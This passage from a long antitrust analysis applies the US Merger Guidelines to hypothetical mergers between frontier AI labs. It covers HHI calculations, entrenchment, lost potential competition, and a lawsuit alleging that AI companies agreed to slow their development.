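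Access for businesses is probably a separate market, because businesses usually pay for the amount they use and connect the model to their own software. The dispute would be over whether that market includes only frontier models. A company that needs invoices sorted can use an older model, or download an open-weight one and run it on its own servers. A company with difficult scientific work may not have those options. If sellers can tell these customers apart and charge them different prices, the Agencies can define a narrower market around the customers with fewer alternatives.

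Coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision, could be an even narrower market. Some companies sell agents that run on models they rent from the labs, so counting brands would overstate the number of independent competitors. If Labs A and B supply the models inside most coding agents, their merger would affect customers who have never dealt with either lab.

The labs also compete to develop frontier models, whether or not they sell them. Sales can't measure shares of that market, so the Agencies might use computing power or research staff, or simply count the credible developers. If they counted Labs A to E as five equals with 20% each, the HHI would be 2,000, and a merger of any two would add 800. By that measure, Deal 3 would raise concentration as much as Deal 1, even though Lab E has never sold anything.

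The last candidate market is the hiring of AI researchers, which falls under Guideline 10. Shares would be measured by employment of people with experience of training frontier models. Suppose Lab A employed 20% of them, Lab B 15% and Lab E 3%. Deal 1 would create an employer with 35% and raise the HHI by 600, and Deal 3 would raise it by 120. The Agencies consider that labour markets can be quite narrow, because changing jobs is difficult, and that concern may arise at lower levels of concentration than in product markets. They also reject the argument that benefits to customers make up for harm to workers. In this industry the harm could go beyond pay, because a researcher who thinks an employer is being reckless can resign and join a rival, and the merger would remove one of the few suitable rivals.

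Because harm in one market is enough, the government would choose the market with the best evidence. That market is more likely to be business access or coding agents than research or hiring, especially since the Kroger judge found too little evidence of harm to workers.

### The two thresholds

Under Guideline 1, the Agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and results in either an HHI above 1,800 or a firm with more than 30% of the market. The 30% figure goes back to *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision.

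The invented market is highly concentrated before any merger, with an HHI of 35² + 30² + 20² + 8² + 7 × 1² = 2,596. When two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the HHI rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², or 2*ab*.

| Deal | Rise in HHI | HHI afterwards | Merged firm's share | Presumed illegal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: A and B | 2,100 | 4,696 | 65% | Yes, on both tests |
| 2: C and D | 320 | 2,916 | 28% | Yes, on the HHI test |
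| 3: A and E | 0 | 2,596 | 35% | No |

Deal 2 exceeds the 2023 thresholds even though its merged share is below 30% and the new firm would still be smaller than Lab A. The market is so concentrated that a 320-point rise in HHI is enough. Arguing that those thresholds are too strict wouldn't help Labs C and D, because Deal 2 also exceeds the 2010 thresholds, which the Congressional Research Service gives as an HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200.

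The lower thresholds matter for small purchases. If Lab A bought one of the labs with 1%, the HHI would rise by 70, without triggering a presumption. If it bought two, the total rise would be 142, enough for a presumption under the 2023 thresholds but not the 2010 ones, and Guideline 8 would let the Agencies consider both purchases together. Sandford and Wong-Ervin complain that a firm with 30% can hardly buy any existing competitor, since adding a rival with just 2% raises the HHI by 120. They also cite Shapiro and Shelanski's finding that the Agencies rarely brought cases close to the thresholds from 2000 to 2020, but Deal 1 is far from the thresholds.

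Labs C and D would probably argue that they had to merge to keep up with A and B. *Brown Shoe* gives that argument some support, because the Supreme Court distinguished mergers that help small companies compete with dominant ones. But Lab C has a fifth of the market. If both deals went ahead, the HHI would reach 5,016 and two firms would hold 93% of sales. Under Guideline 7, the Agencies would treat such a trend towards concentration as a reason to worry more about each deal. They had planned to make it a separate ground for objecting, but in the final version they reduced it to what their chief economists, quoted by Sandford and Wong-Ervin, call a "plus factor".

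### What real shares look like

The labs publish little about their sales by product, so public estimates of market share come from outsiders whose methods and interests vary. In December 2025 Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares put the HHI at 2,770 or a little more. A merger of Anthropic and OpenAI would add 2,160 points and create a firm with 67%, which is close to Deal 1. For coding, Menlo put Anthropic at 54% and OpenAI at 21%, so a merger would add 2,268 points.

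In consumer assistants, a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise concentration by about 260 points, an eighth of the rise in business access. That figure uses January 2026 shares of visits to the main assistants' websites from Similarweb, which measures internet traffic. ChatGPT had about 65%, Google's Gemini about 21% and Anthropic's Claude about 2%.

The choice of market could determine whether a merger is presumed illegal. If Google and Anthropic merged, the HHI for visits to assistants would rise by only about 85 points and the merged firm would have about 23% of visits, so there would be no presumption. In business access, the same merger would raise the HHI by 1,680 points and create a firm with a 61% share, so the presumption would apply.

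A court wouldn't accept any of these figures as they stand. Similarweb counts website visits worldwide, not sales, and leaves out people who use an app. Menlo has a financial interest in one of the companies it ranks. All these estimates are also many months old, which the labs would stress. The labs' headline revenues wouldn't solve the problem, because they combine subscriptions with business contracts and are often a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The Agencies would obtain sales by product from the merging labs through a second request, and could demand data from the other labs as well.

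### Do the shares predict anything?

The parties' best answer is that leadership in AI changes too quickly for last year's shares to matter. Menlo's own series helps them, since it put OpenAI at 50% of business spending in 2023 and Anthropic at 12%, but had Anthropic ahead two years later.

The main authority for this argument is *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), in which the Supreme Court allowed a merger of coal producers despite their high shares of past production. One of them, United Electric, had few reserves not already committed under long-term contracts. It could not compete for much new business, so its past sales overstated its future strength.

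The merging firms in *Baker Hughes* made drilling rigs. Customers bought so few that a single contract could change a firm's market share dramatically, and the appeals court agreed that the shares were a poor guide.

Neither case fits Deal 1 very well. In *General Dynamics*, one firm was weaker than it looked for a specific reason. The equivalent for Lab B would be proof that it had run out of computing power or money, or that its best researchers had left. Volatile shares alone are not such proof. If the lead keeps passing between Labs A and B, that suggests they are each other's strongest competitors, and the merger would end the competition that makes the shares volatile. Frontier labs also sell to so many customers that one lost contract does not distort their shares as it did with drilling rigs.

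The labs would argue next that newcomers and open-weight models would replace the lost competition. The Agencies accept this only if entry would be timely, likely and sufficient. Timely entry must replace the lost competition before the merger has any effect. A new lab would have to secure chips, hire a team and train a model from scratch, and by then the merged lab might be a generation ahead. An existing developer could move faster, and the seven small labs are the obvious candidates.

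The parties would have to show that entry is likely. If it would be profitable to challenge the leading labs, somebody should already be planning to do so, and the Agencies ask why the merger would prompt entry that nobody had planned without it. The parties could say that some customers dislike depending on a single supplier and would pay to support another. That is plausible for large companies and governments, but it would need evidence from the customers themselves.

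Sufficiency is the most demanding test, because an entrant must at least match the scale, strength and durability of one of the merging firms. A developer with 1% of sales would have to grow into a competitor comparable to Lab B. Open-weight models might hold down prices for ordinary work, but if they trail the frontier by several months, they can't replace the rivalry over who releases the best model. Menlo's estimate that open-source models' share of business use fell from 19% to 11% in a year doesn't help the parties' case.

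Labs A and B could argue that the threat of entry by Lab E restrains them, though they would have to show that Lab E could replace Lab B. Sandford and Wong-Ervin see a tension in the Agencies' approach, because if potential entrants matter enough to protect from takeover, they should also restrain the firms already in the market. In the draft, the Agencies said that a perceived potential entrant does not override the harm from a merger of existing competitors. In the final version, they say only that such an entrant "may not meet that standard", which leaves room for the labs' argument.

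If the parties show that new entrants would replace the lost competition, they undermine their own safety justification. In the 2013 race model, Deal 1 helps only because it removes Lab A's closest rival. The Guidelines' sufficiency test roughly requires an entrant as capable as Lab B, which would return the model's chance of disaster to 80%. A lab could avoid the contradiction by claiming that entrants would compete on price and not on speed, but it would need to explain why.

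### Rivalry over research and release dates

Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 2*, the Agencies can also make their case by showing directly that the merging firms compete hard with each other, whatever their market shares. This includes competition to develop products that are not yet on sale. The more the firms have influenced each other's behaviour, sales, profits or valuation, the more substantial the Agencies consider the competition between them.

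The Agencies look for evidence in ordinary business records, such as documents in which one firm tracks another's prices, output or innovation plans and responds to them. They also look at what happened after earlier mergers or when firms entered or left the market, and at how readily customers switch. In Deal 1 they would want the labs' internal messages about release dates. A message showing that Lab A cut its safety tests from eight weeks to three because Lab B was about to launch would be strong evidence of racing and, under Guideline 2, of competition that the merger would eliminate.

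The merger would make it less costly for Lab A to raise its price. Suppose customers who leave Lab A spread themselves among the other labs in proportion to those labs' shares, so that of every 100 who leave, 46 go to Lab B, 31 to C, 12 to D and 11 to the small labs. Suppose also that half of Lab B's revenue from a customer is profit. Before the merger, if Lab A loses $100 of sales by raising its price, it recovers none of that money. After the merger, $46 of those sales go to Lab B, and the $23 profit on them offsets part of the merged company's loss.

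The same applies to delay. If Lab A postpones a release by two months and some customers leave, almost half of them now go to a lab with the same owner. The merged firm therefore loses fewer customers by delaying, which is how the merger would slow the race. The labs would call this time for safety testing, but merger economists would call it a reduced incentive to innovate.

The rivalry in Deal 2 is weaker. Of every 100 customers who leave Lab C, only 10 would go to Lab D, and of every 100 who leave Lab D, about 22 would go to Lab C. These numbers could be much higher if the two labs specialised in the same thing, such as cheap models for businesses. Without evidence of that, the government would do better to start with the HHI.

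Deal 1 might also soften competition from the labs that don't take part. In a note to Guideline 2, the Agencies explain that when merging firms compete less aggressively, their rivals can do the same. In the race model, this is part of the benefit. In Gan's main case, AI that surpasses human scientists arrives 51 months later under the common rule on research spending, which is the kind of delay that someone worried about catastrophe wants. A reviewer under Guideline 2 could cite the same 51 months as an estimate of how much longer customers would wait for better products, although Deal 1 alone would cause a much smaller delay.

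The labs' safety argument strengthens the case against the merger, because evidence that competition between them drives the pace of development is also evidence that the merger would end substantial competition. They could still argue that safety is part of quality, and that customers would choose more thoroughly tested models if they could judge safety for themselves. Surveys or contracts showing that customers pay for safety would make this argument much stronger. But it only helps with risks that customers care about when they buy, and a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

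### The risk of coordination

Under Guideline 3, the Agencies consider whether a merger increases the risk of coordination, either by explicit agreement or by firms quietly following one another. Coordination can cover any aspect of competition, including product features, so the pace of development would qualify. The Agencies presume an increased risk if any one of three primary factors is present: a highly concentrated market, previous coordination or attempts at it, or the loss of a maverick, a firm that disrupts the others.

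Deals 1 and 2 both meet the first factor on the HHI figures alone. After Deal 1, the merged lab and Lab C would together have 85% of sales, so an understanding between two companies would cover most of the market. Deal 2 might also remove a maverick if Lab D were the lab that kept undercutting the others.

The Agencies also consider how easily firms can observe each other, though this factor is less decisive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such visibility helps labs keep to a moderate pace. The Agencies treat it as a warning sign because a firm that can see a rival break an understanding can punish that rival.

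Recent events are relevant to past coordination. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The law firm Holland & Knight describes his three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside the labs with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits, which might cover the computing power used in training, how labs structure training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Third, the coordination would extend to other governments.

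Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the call the same day. Amodei had seen the legal problem. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wrote that it would help if the government mediated between the labs or at least enabled their discussions, and that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

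Six days later, four subscribers to AI assistants filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They say this makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they seek an injunction and damages of three times their losses.

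Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. Their timeline starts with Amodei's request for a waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the waiver request proves the companies knew the risk, and that the decision to go ahead proves intent.

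If Labs A, B and C had said and done the same before Deal 1, the government would have a fairly good argument that it counts under Guideline 3. The Agencies count failed attempts to coordinate as well as successful ones, because an attempt suggests that the firms thought coordination was feasible. They don't need to prove that anyone broke the law. The three labs hold 85% of sales, and they would have discussed how fast to compete, even though their intentions were good. Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could be characterised as an output restriction, which courts treat as one of the most serious kinds of agreement between competitors.

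The labs could reply that asking for a waiver is the opposite of secret collusion. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, companies generally don't violate antitrust law by jointly asking the government for something, even a rule that would reduce competition. The *Buist* plaintiffs make a similar distinction. Their complaint, as quoted by CBS News, is about rivals who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Treating a request for permission as evidence of collusion would also discourage companies from asking.

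The essay is therefore weak evidence on its own, and so are short public endorsements of it. An embedded evaluator, for instance, requires no agreement between competitors. The weeks of joint work that Lehane confirmed could be much stronger evidence, depending on what the companies discussed. The Agencies could reasonably call the work attempted coordination if it covered release dates or limits on training, but if the companies compared methods for testing models, it may have had little to do with limiting competition. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the coordination began to take shape months before September, but this is only an allegation. Merger reviewers could learn more than the plaintiffs have so far, because a second request would give them the labs' internal documents.

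The government might not need this evidence in Deal 1, because the concentration figures already create the presumption. But if the labs persuaded a judge that their shares were too volatile to mean much, the government could rely on evidence of their conduct instead.

A merger would also change which law applies. Two separate labs that agree to slow down risk liability under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, as the *Buist* defendants now do. Once merged, they would be one company, and *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under Section 1. Deal 1 would therefore let Labs A and B lawfully coordinate a slowdown that would be legally risky for them to agree on as rivals. A judge would probably notice that, particularly if the labs proposed the merger soon after a failed attempt at a pacing agreement.

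If the labs gave the natural explanation for merging, that they tried and failed to agree on a common pace, they would be admitting to a failed attempt at coordination under Guideline 3. It would be safer to say, if it were true, that they asked the government for permission to coordinate, did not get it, and never discussed pace with each other.

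## Test for entrenchment of a dominant position

Buying Lab E adds nothing to Lab A's market share, so the Agencies might base their case against Deal 3 on Guideline 6. It covers mergers that entrench a dominant position, by raising barriers to competition or removing a threat, or that extend the position into another market.

The Agencies first ask whether one of the merging firms is already dominant, based on direct evidence of durable market power or market shares that indicate it. If so, they examine where that power comes from and whether the merger would reinforce it. They look more closely when the power is stronger and more durable.

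The Agencies don't object to a firm that grows by competing better, as Lab A would if it used Lab E's researchers to build better models and won customers with them. If Lab A bought Lab E mainly to keep others from using its models, that would be entrenchment. One purchase could do both, and the Agencies would read Lab A's internal documents to see what it expected from the deal.

### Does any lab have durable market power?

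Guideline 6 sets no minimum share for dominance. According to a PYMNTS (2024) column, the Agencies' chief economists described durable market power as the trigger for an entrenchment concern. The column interprets this to mean that barriers to entry matter as well as a share above 30%. Lab A's 35% share exceeds that figure, but its lead might last only until Lab B's next release.

Google's search business is a clear recent example of durable power. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and in September 2025 he ruled on remedies (*United States v. Google LLC*, 2025). Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default, and these payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021. It used the data from those searches to improve its results, while competitors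 received too few searches to catch up. Mehta described the market as frozen for more than ten years.

He described generative AI very differently. Google had urged him to leave that market alone because it was so competitive, and he largely agreed that it was.

| | General search | Generative AI, spring 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest share | Google had 94.9% of mobile searches and Bing 1.3% | OpenAI estimated its own US share at about 85% in December 2024 |
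| New competitors | None had entered since the first trial | Grok and DeepSeek reached the top ten for performance within months |
| Investment | An early witness called it Silicon Valley's "biggest no fly zone" | Capital was plentiful, and OpenAI had just raised $40 billion |
| Quality | No rival came close to Google overall | The lead kept changing hands, usually by small margins |

An 85% market share would normally suggest dominance, but Google's estimates of daily queries in March 2025 put ChatGPT at only about 70% of the total for six large products. The two figures measure different things, and neither measures sales. Still, a reviewer should assess the quality of a lab's models separately from its hold on customers, because labs may overtake each other constantly on quality while most people keep using the assistant they already know.

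The best direct evidence would be what happened to Lab A's sales after Lab B released a better model. Lab A has little power if customers left within weeks, but considerable power if they stayed for a year and accepted a price rise, even if its models were rarely the best. The leader in business access changed between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that business customers, at least, do leave.

The FTC struggled to find direct evidence in its case against Meta, which it accused of keeping a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg rejected the claim in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The FTC pointed to Meta's high profits, but he said these could also come from good management or from risky investments that had paid off. The FTC also argued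 that showing users more ads amounted to raising the price, but he found that both the apps and the ads had improved. Frontier labs could argue at least as easily that their products have improved, since their models get better with each generation.

Lab A's 35% share is therefore a weak basis for calling it dominant, unless the government can show that it keeps its customers when its models fall behind. The 65% share that Deal 1 would create is much stronger evidence of dominance, but neither lab holds that share before the merger. Under Guideline 6 the Agencies usually start from the position a firm already holds, so they would challenge Deal 1 mainly on the market shares involved and the competition it would end between the two labs. If the merged lab then bought Lab E, the Agencies could treat the 65% share as its existing position.

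### How a merger can protect or extend a lead

The Agencies' first example of a barrier is the cost of switching suppliers. Suppose a company pays Lab A $100,000 a month and could get the same service from Lab B for $90,000. Moving its prompts, tests and connected software costs $180,000 by hand, or $60,000 with a tool from an independent firm. The company expects to reconsider its choice in a year, and Lab B would save it $120,000 in that time, so it would switch only if it could use the tool. If Lab A bought the toolmaker and withdrew the product, it could charge up to $15,000 a month more than Lab B without losing this customer, compared with $5,000 while the tool is on sale.

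Some services make switching easier by working with several suppliers. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai, which Mehta mentions, lets people chat with models from several labs. Businesses can use routing services, which send each request to whichever model is cheapest or best for it. If Lab A bought a popular router, it could steer requests to its own models, or take months to add Lab B's latest release. The Agencies give a similar example, in which a closed messaging service buys an app that sends messages across several competing services. Even a router with tiny revenues may be an important acquisition, because it makes every lab easier to replace.

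A merger can also deprive rivals of scale. Suppose the invented market is worth $20 billion a year and training a frontier model costs $2 billion. Training would then cost 29% of Lab A's annual sales, but ten times the annual sales of a lab with 1% of the market. The Agencies wouldn't object to this gap if Lab A had won its customers by competing, but they would be concerned if a merger cut rivals off from customers they need to grow. Suppose the lab with 1% makes 60% of its sales through a cloud company's catalogue of models. If Lab A bought the cloud company and removed the smaller lab from the catalogue, the smaller lab's annual sales would fall from $200 million to $80 million, unless its customers bought its models elsewhere.

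The same could happen with computing power. If Lab A bought a data-centre company that rents chips to the small labs and let their contracts lapse, those labs would have to train smaller models. The Agencies could also use Guideline 5, under which they would not have to prove that Lab A was dominant.

User data is harder to assess. Google's advantage came from receiving far more searches than anyone else, especially rare ones. Mehta found that language models had reduced the need for user data in search without removing it. Conversations with an assistant may help a lab improve its models, and the labs' training records would be the best evidence of how much.

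A merger could create a dominant firm even if neither lab was dominant before. The Agencies' example is a market with strong network effects, where rivals voluntarily connect their services. After a merger, the combined firm may have so many users that it benefits from disconnecting its rivals. Labs A and B might let their customers' agents work with those of smaller labs while they need the goodwill, then stop once the merged firm has 65% of sales.

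The Agencies also consider nascent threats, which are firms that could grow into serious rivals of a dominant one. These firms often start in a niche, where they might serve a narrow group, such as hospitals that need a model on their own servers, or offer only part of what the leader offers. Chatbots are an example in search. Mehta found that they could not replace a search engine and that few people used them for shopping or to find a particular website. But tens of millions were already asking them questions they would once have typed into a search engine, and he concluded that generative AI was a potential threat to Google's dominance.

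Finally, a merger can help a firm extend its dominance into a related market, typically by tying or bundling products. A company that controlled search could buy a lab and offer phone makers its search engine only if they also installed the lab's assistant. This is why Mehta's remedies cover AI products. Google may no longer require phone makers to install its Gemini assistant to license its app store. According to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025), the final judgment of 5 December 2025 set up a six-year framework.

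### Technological transitions

The Agencies take particular care when an industry is moving from one technology to another. Barriers to entry can then matter less, and newcomers get a chance to win customers before established firms adapt. A dominant firm might use mergers to prevent this, either by buying a newcomer or by buying what it needs to rebuild its advantage in the new technology.

Search is going through such a transition. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, which he attributed to AI chatbots. He thought companies using the new technology, such as OpenAI and Perplexity, could seriously compete to replace Google as Safari's default, but doubted that existing search companies could. Mehta let Google keep paying for default placement, partly because he was encouraged that AI companies now had the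 money and technology to compete for it.

The frontier labs are the newcomers in that account, but one lab can also be an incumbent relative to another. Suppose Lab A's main advantage is having the most computing power, and Lab E finds a way to train equally good models with a tenth as much. Lab A's advantage would shrink quickly, and buying Lab E would let Lab A decide who else could use the method.

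This argument is difficult for the government because it has to show both that Lab A's power is durable and that the technology is changing fast enough to threaten it. In search, both could be true because Google faced no serious challenge for over a decade before chatbots arrived. The market for frontier models has had no comparable period of stability. If every lab's lead is fragile, perhaps none is dominant enough for Guideline 6 to apply.

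### The deals and a variant

Guideline 6 adds little to the case against Deal 1, because Lab B is already an established rival.

In Deal 3 the Agencies would have to establish that Lab A is dominant and that Lab E threatens its dominance. The safety argument could help them establish the threat, because Lab A's claim that the purchase would reduce racing implies that Lab E is a serious rival. If Lab E is far behind, the deal may not threaten competition much, but it also wouldn't slow the race.

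The Agencies could treat Lab E as a nascent threat even if it never intended to sell anything, because they also count firms that could help other rivals grow. Lab E could do this by licensing its models or safety methods to Labs C and D. A small lab that can't afford a large safety team might need such a supplier more than it needs another competitor. If the Agencies could not show that Lab A was dominant, they would have to rely on the other Guidelines, where the probability that Lab E would enter matters more.

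Suppose a search company with 90% of searches buys Lab B. This would be the strongest case under Guideline 6. The buyer's dominance would be fairly easy to prove, especially if the buyer were Google, which a court has already found to have a monopoly. The government could argue that the purchase removes a threat to the buyer's dominance in search and extends that dominance into AI. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* supports the second argument. It criticises Judge Mehta for overlooking that no AI rival has a customer base like Google's, and that Google's search revenue helped to pay for its cloud infrastructure.

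The buyer would argue that its money would make Lab B a stronger competitor to Lab A, and that AI companies routinely promote their assistants through their other products. Mehta accepted the second point when he refused to stop Google from favouring Gemini in its own browser. He noted that Meta offers its assistant through Instagram and WhatsApp, and that xAI offers Grok through X. But he was considering products that Google had developed itself. The Agencies could accept that companies promote their own assistants this way and still object when a search monopolist buys the company most likely to take its users.

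The buyer could hardly claim that the deal would slow the race, because a stronger Lab B would shorten Lab A's lead.

If the buyer were a cloud company, the government would first have to prove that the company dominates cloud computing. It might then argue that the company would sell Lab B's models only on its own cloud, making it costly for the models' users to change cloud providers, or that the company would give Lab B the chips that other labs rent from it.

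Antitrust agencies might not notice a small stake in an AI firm. In the Google search case, the plaintiffs wanted Google, which has already invested in Anthropic, to report its deals with AI firms even when they were too small to require an HSR filing. Judge Mehta refused because Google's violation had not involved any acquisition.

### When safety depends on staying ahead

If the race model is right, a merged A and B would want to keep Lab C and any newcomers well behind. The merged lab could do this by building better models faster, which the Agencies would welcome, but speeding up would defeat the purpose of the merger. The alternative is to hold the others back, which is very close to what the Agencies mean by entrenchment.

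The merged lab might be tempted to use regulation to entrench its position. Suppose it supports a law that requires a licence to train frontier models, and the tests and security needed to get one cost $100 million a year. That is less than 1% of the merged lab's $13 billion in sales, but half the sales of a lab with $200 million. A new lab with no sales would have to raise the money before it earned anything. The merged lab could honestly believe that the licence was necessary and still benefit from having fewer rivals.

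Limits on computing power could help or hurt newcomers. If the same limit applied to everyone, it would hold back the leader most, and smaller labs could catch up. But if existing models were exempt, or each lab's allowance depended on how much it had used before, the limit would preserve the current ranking. The merged lab would already have its most powerful models, and no newcomer could lawfully train an equivalent.

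The labs could support licensing laws without merging. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine generally protects companies that lobby for such laws, so the Agencies couldn't treat the lobbying itself as a violation. They could ask whether the merger would make the barrier to entry higher or more likely. It might, if Lab B had been the main opponent of licensing, or if the merged lab would own the only testing service that met the legal standard.

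Nearly every safety rule costs small companies proportionally more, but some rules may be worth it because they stop a careless developer from causing a disaster. If the Agencies treated support for regulation as a sign of bad intent, labs would have a reason to oppose useful laws. It would be fairer to look at the details of what the merged lab proposed. A fee that rose with sales, or a public testing service open to everyone, would count in its favour. An internal message describing the licence as a way to keep Lab C out would count heavily against it.

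The Agencies also warn that a firm whose dominance is secure may have less reason to improve its products. The labs would answer that a secure firm has time to be careful. Both effects are possible, and the Agencies have no formula for weighing them. They would apply the rebuttal rules to any benefit the labs claimed, which includes asking whether the labs could achieve it by contract instead of merging.

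### The case law and its limits

The Agencies cite *FTC v. Procter & Gamble* (1967) for the basic theory. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against Procter's purchase of Clorox, the leading maker of household bleach. Procter sold detergents but not bleach, and the Court reasoned that newcomers would be more reluctant to take on Procter than the much smaller Clorox. Because the company already dominant in the bleach market was the one being bought, the closest equivalent in the invented market would be a huge search or cloud company buying Lab A. The case fits Lab A's purchase of Lab E less closely.

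*United States v. Microsoft* (2001) is more useful on nascent threats. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly against Netscape's browser and the Java programming technology, neither of which could yet replace an operating system. The court said it would be contrary to the Sherman Act to let monopolists "squash nascent, albeit unproven, competitors at will". The Agencies draw on the case when they consider whether a merger also violates Section 2 of that act, which bans monopolisation. They ask whether the merger is reasonably capable of contributing significantly to preserving monopoly power. This standard would help the government if Lab E's prospects were uncertain, but it wouldn't help prove that Lab A had a monopoly.

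The Meta ruling is the most serious recent setback for this kind of case. The FTC sued eight years after the Instagram purchase, which it had originally allowed. Judge Boasberg held that the statute the FTC sued under covers only present or imminent violations, so the agency had to prove that Meta still had monopoly power at the time of trial. By then TikTok and YouTube had become close substitutes for Meta's apps. Dechert's *FTC v. Meta Platforms* (2025) notes that defendants in other fast-changing industries can cite his emphasis on change, and suggests the lesson for the FTC may be to act quickly.

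The ruling is less of an obstacle to blocking a merger in advance. The FTC can sue over a violation that is about to happen, and under Section 7 it doesn't need to prove monopoly power. But if the Agencies let Deal 3 through and the FTC sued to undo it in 2034, it would have to show that Lab A had monopoly power at that time. This makes the original review more important, even though that is when the Agencies know least about what Lab E could become.

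The FTC announced on 20 January 2026 that it would appeal Meta's win, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). Its spokesman said that Meta's market power had been obvious in 2020, the year of the lawsuit. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports the FTC's main argument on timing, that the judge should have looked at Meta's power at the time the agency sued. More than two dozen state attorneys general support the appeal. The case was still pending on 27 August 2026, when a group supporting Meta filed the brief described in Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026).

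Critics think entrenchment is an outdated theory. *Procter & Gamble* comes from a period when courts distrusted large companies as such. Since then, courts have mostly applied the consumer welfare standard, under which they ask whether a merger will raise prices, reduce output or stifle innovation. Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines* argues that the Agencies have departed from that standard. On this view, if Lab A and Lab E together would offer better models at the same price, it shouldn't matter that Lab C would find it harder to compete. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, complains that the Agencies could stop almost any deal by defining dominance in "whatever nebulous way" they choose.

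Moss (2024) disagrees in a reply published by the Progressive Policy Institute, calling the theory a "needed response" to businesses that expand through platforms and ecosystems. The Agencies' text also addresses part of the criticism, since they exclude growth that comes from competing better and consider evidence that a merger would benefit customers. The final Guideline 6 does not include the 30% test for dominance that the Mercatus Center describes.

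But the trade group is right that removing that number also made the standard vaguer. Whether a lab with 35% of a market that changes every few months counts as dominant could depend on which evidence an official finds persuasive. The objection is much weaker if a search monopolist buys Lab B, because the government could then rely on a judge's finding of monopoly power after a full trial.

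## Test for lost potential competition

Under Guideline 4, the Agencies could challenge Deal 3 without proving that Lab A is dominant. They would argue that Lab E might have started selling its own models and that the purchase ends that possibility. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 4* applies this theory to any concentrated market, which for this purpose means one with an HHI above 1,000. The invented market has an HHI of 2,596.

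Guideline 4 has no presumption like the one in Guideline 1, so the Agencies have to assess how likely entry was. In a more concentrated market, a lower probability of entry is enough to concern them. They give no formula, but a rough calculation illustrates the reasoning. Suppose Lab E would win 10% of sales, taking customers from each lab in proportion to that lab's size. The last column shows how likely its entry must be for the expected fall in the HHI to reach 100 points, the threshold for a significant change in Guideline 1.

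| Market | HHI without Lab E | HHI with Lab E at 10% | Fall | Chance of entry needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten equal labs | 1,000 | 910 | 90 | Even certainty is too little |
| Guideline 1's threshold | 1,800 | 1,558 | 242 | 41% |
| The invented market | 2,596 | 2,203 | 393 | 25% |
| The invented market after Deal 1 | 4,696 | 3,904 | 792 | 13% |

The 100-point figure is arbitrary, but with any figure the required probability would fall as concentration rose. If Labs A and B had already merged, the Agencies would have reason to worry about losing even a fairly unlikely entrant.

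### Actual and perceived entrants

The Agencies use two tests, and a merger can fail either. The first concerns actual potential competition, meaning competition that would have arrived later. The Agencies ask whether one of the merging firms had a reasonable probability of entering the market other than through an anticompetitive merger. They also ask whether its entry was substantially likely to make the market less concentrated or bring other significant benefits, such as lower prices or more innovation. If the market is highly concentrated, they infer from a reasonable probability of entry that the benefits would have been significant, unless there is substantial direct evidence that the effect would have been tiny.

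The second test concerns perceived potential competition, the pressure that possible entry already puts on firms in the market. For example, a lab might keep its prices down because it thinks a newcomer is about to enter. The Agencies ask whether a firm in the market could reasonably consider the outsider a potential entrant, and whether the outsider is likely to influence how existing firms compete. Objective evidence that Lab E could enter may be enough for both parts, even without messages in which Lab A's managers worry about Lab E.

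The two tests can give different results when rivals misjudge a lab's plans. If Lab E were preparing a launch that nobody suspected, buying it would remove future competition but no present pressure. The purchase would remove only present pressure if Lab E had privately decided never to sell anything but Lab A still feared a launch.

### What the courts have required

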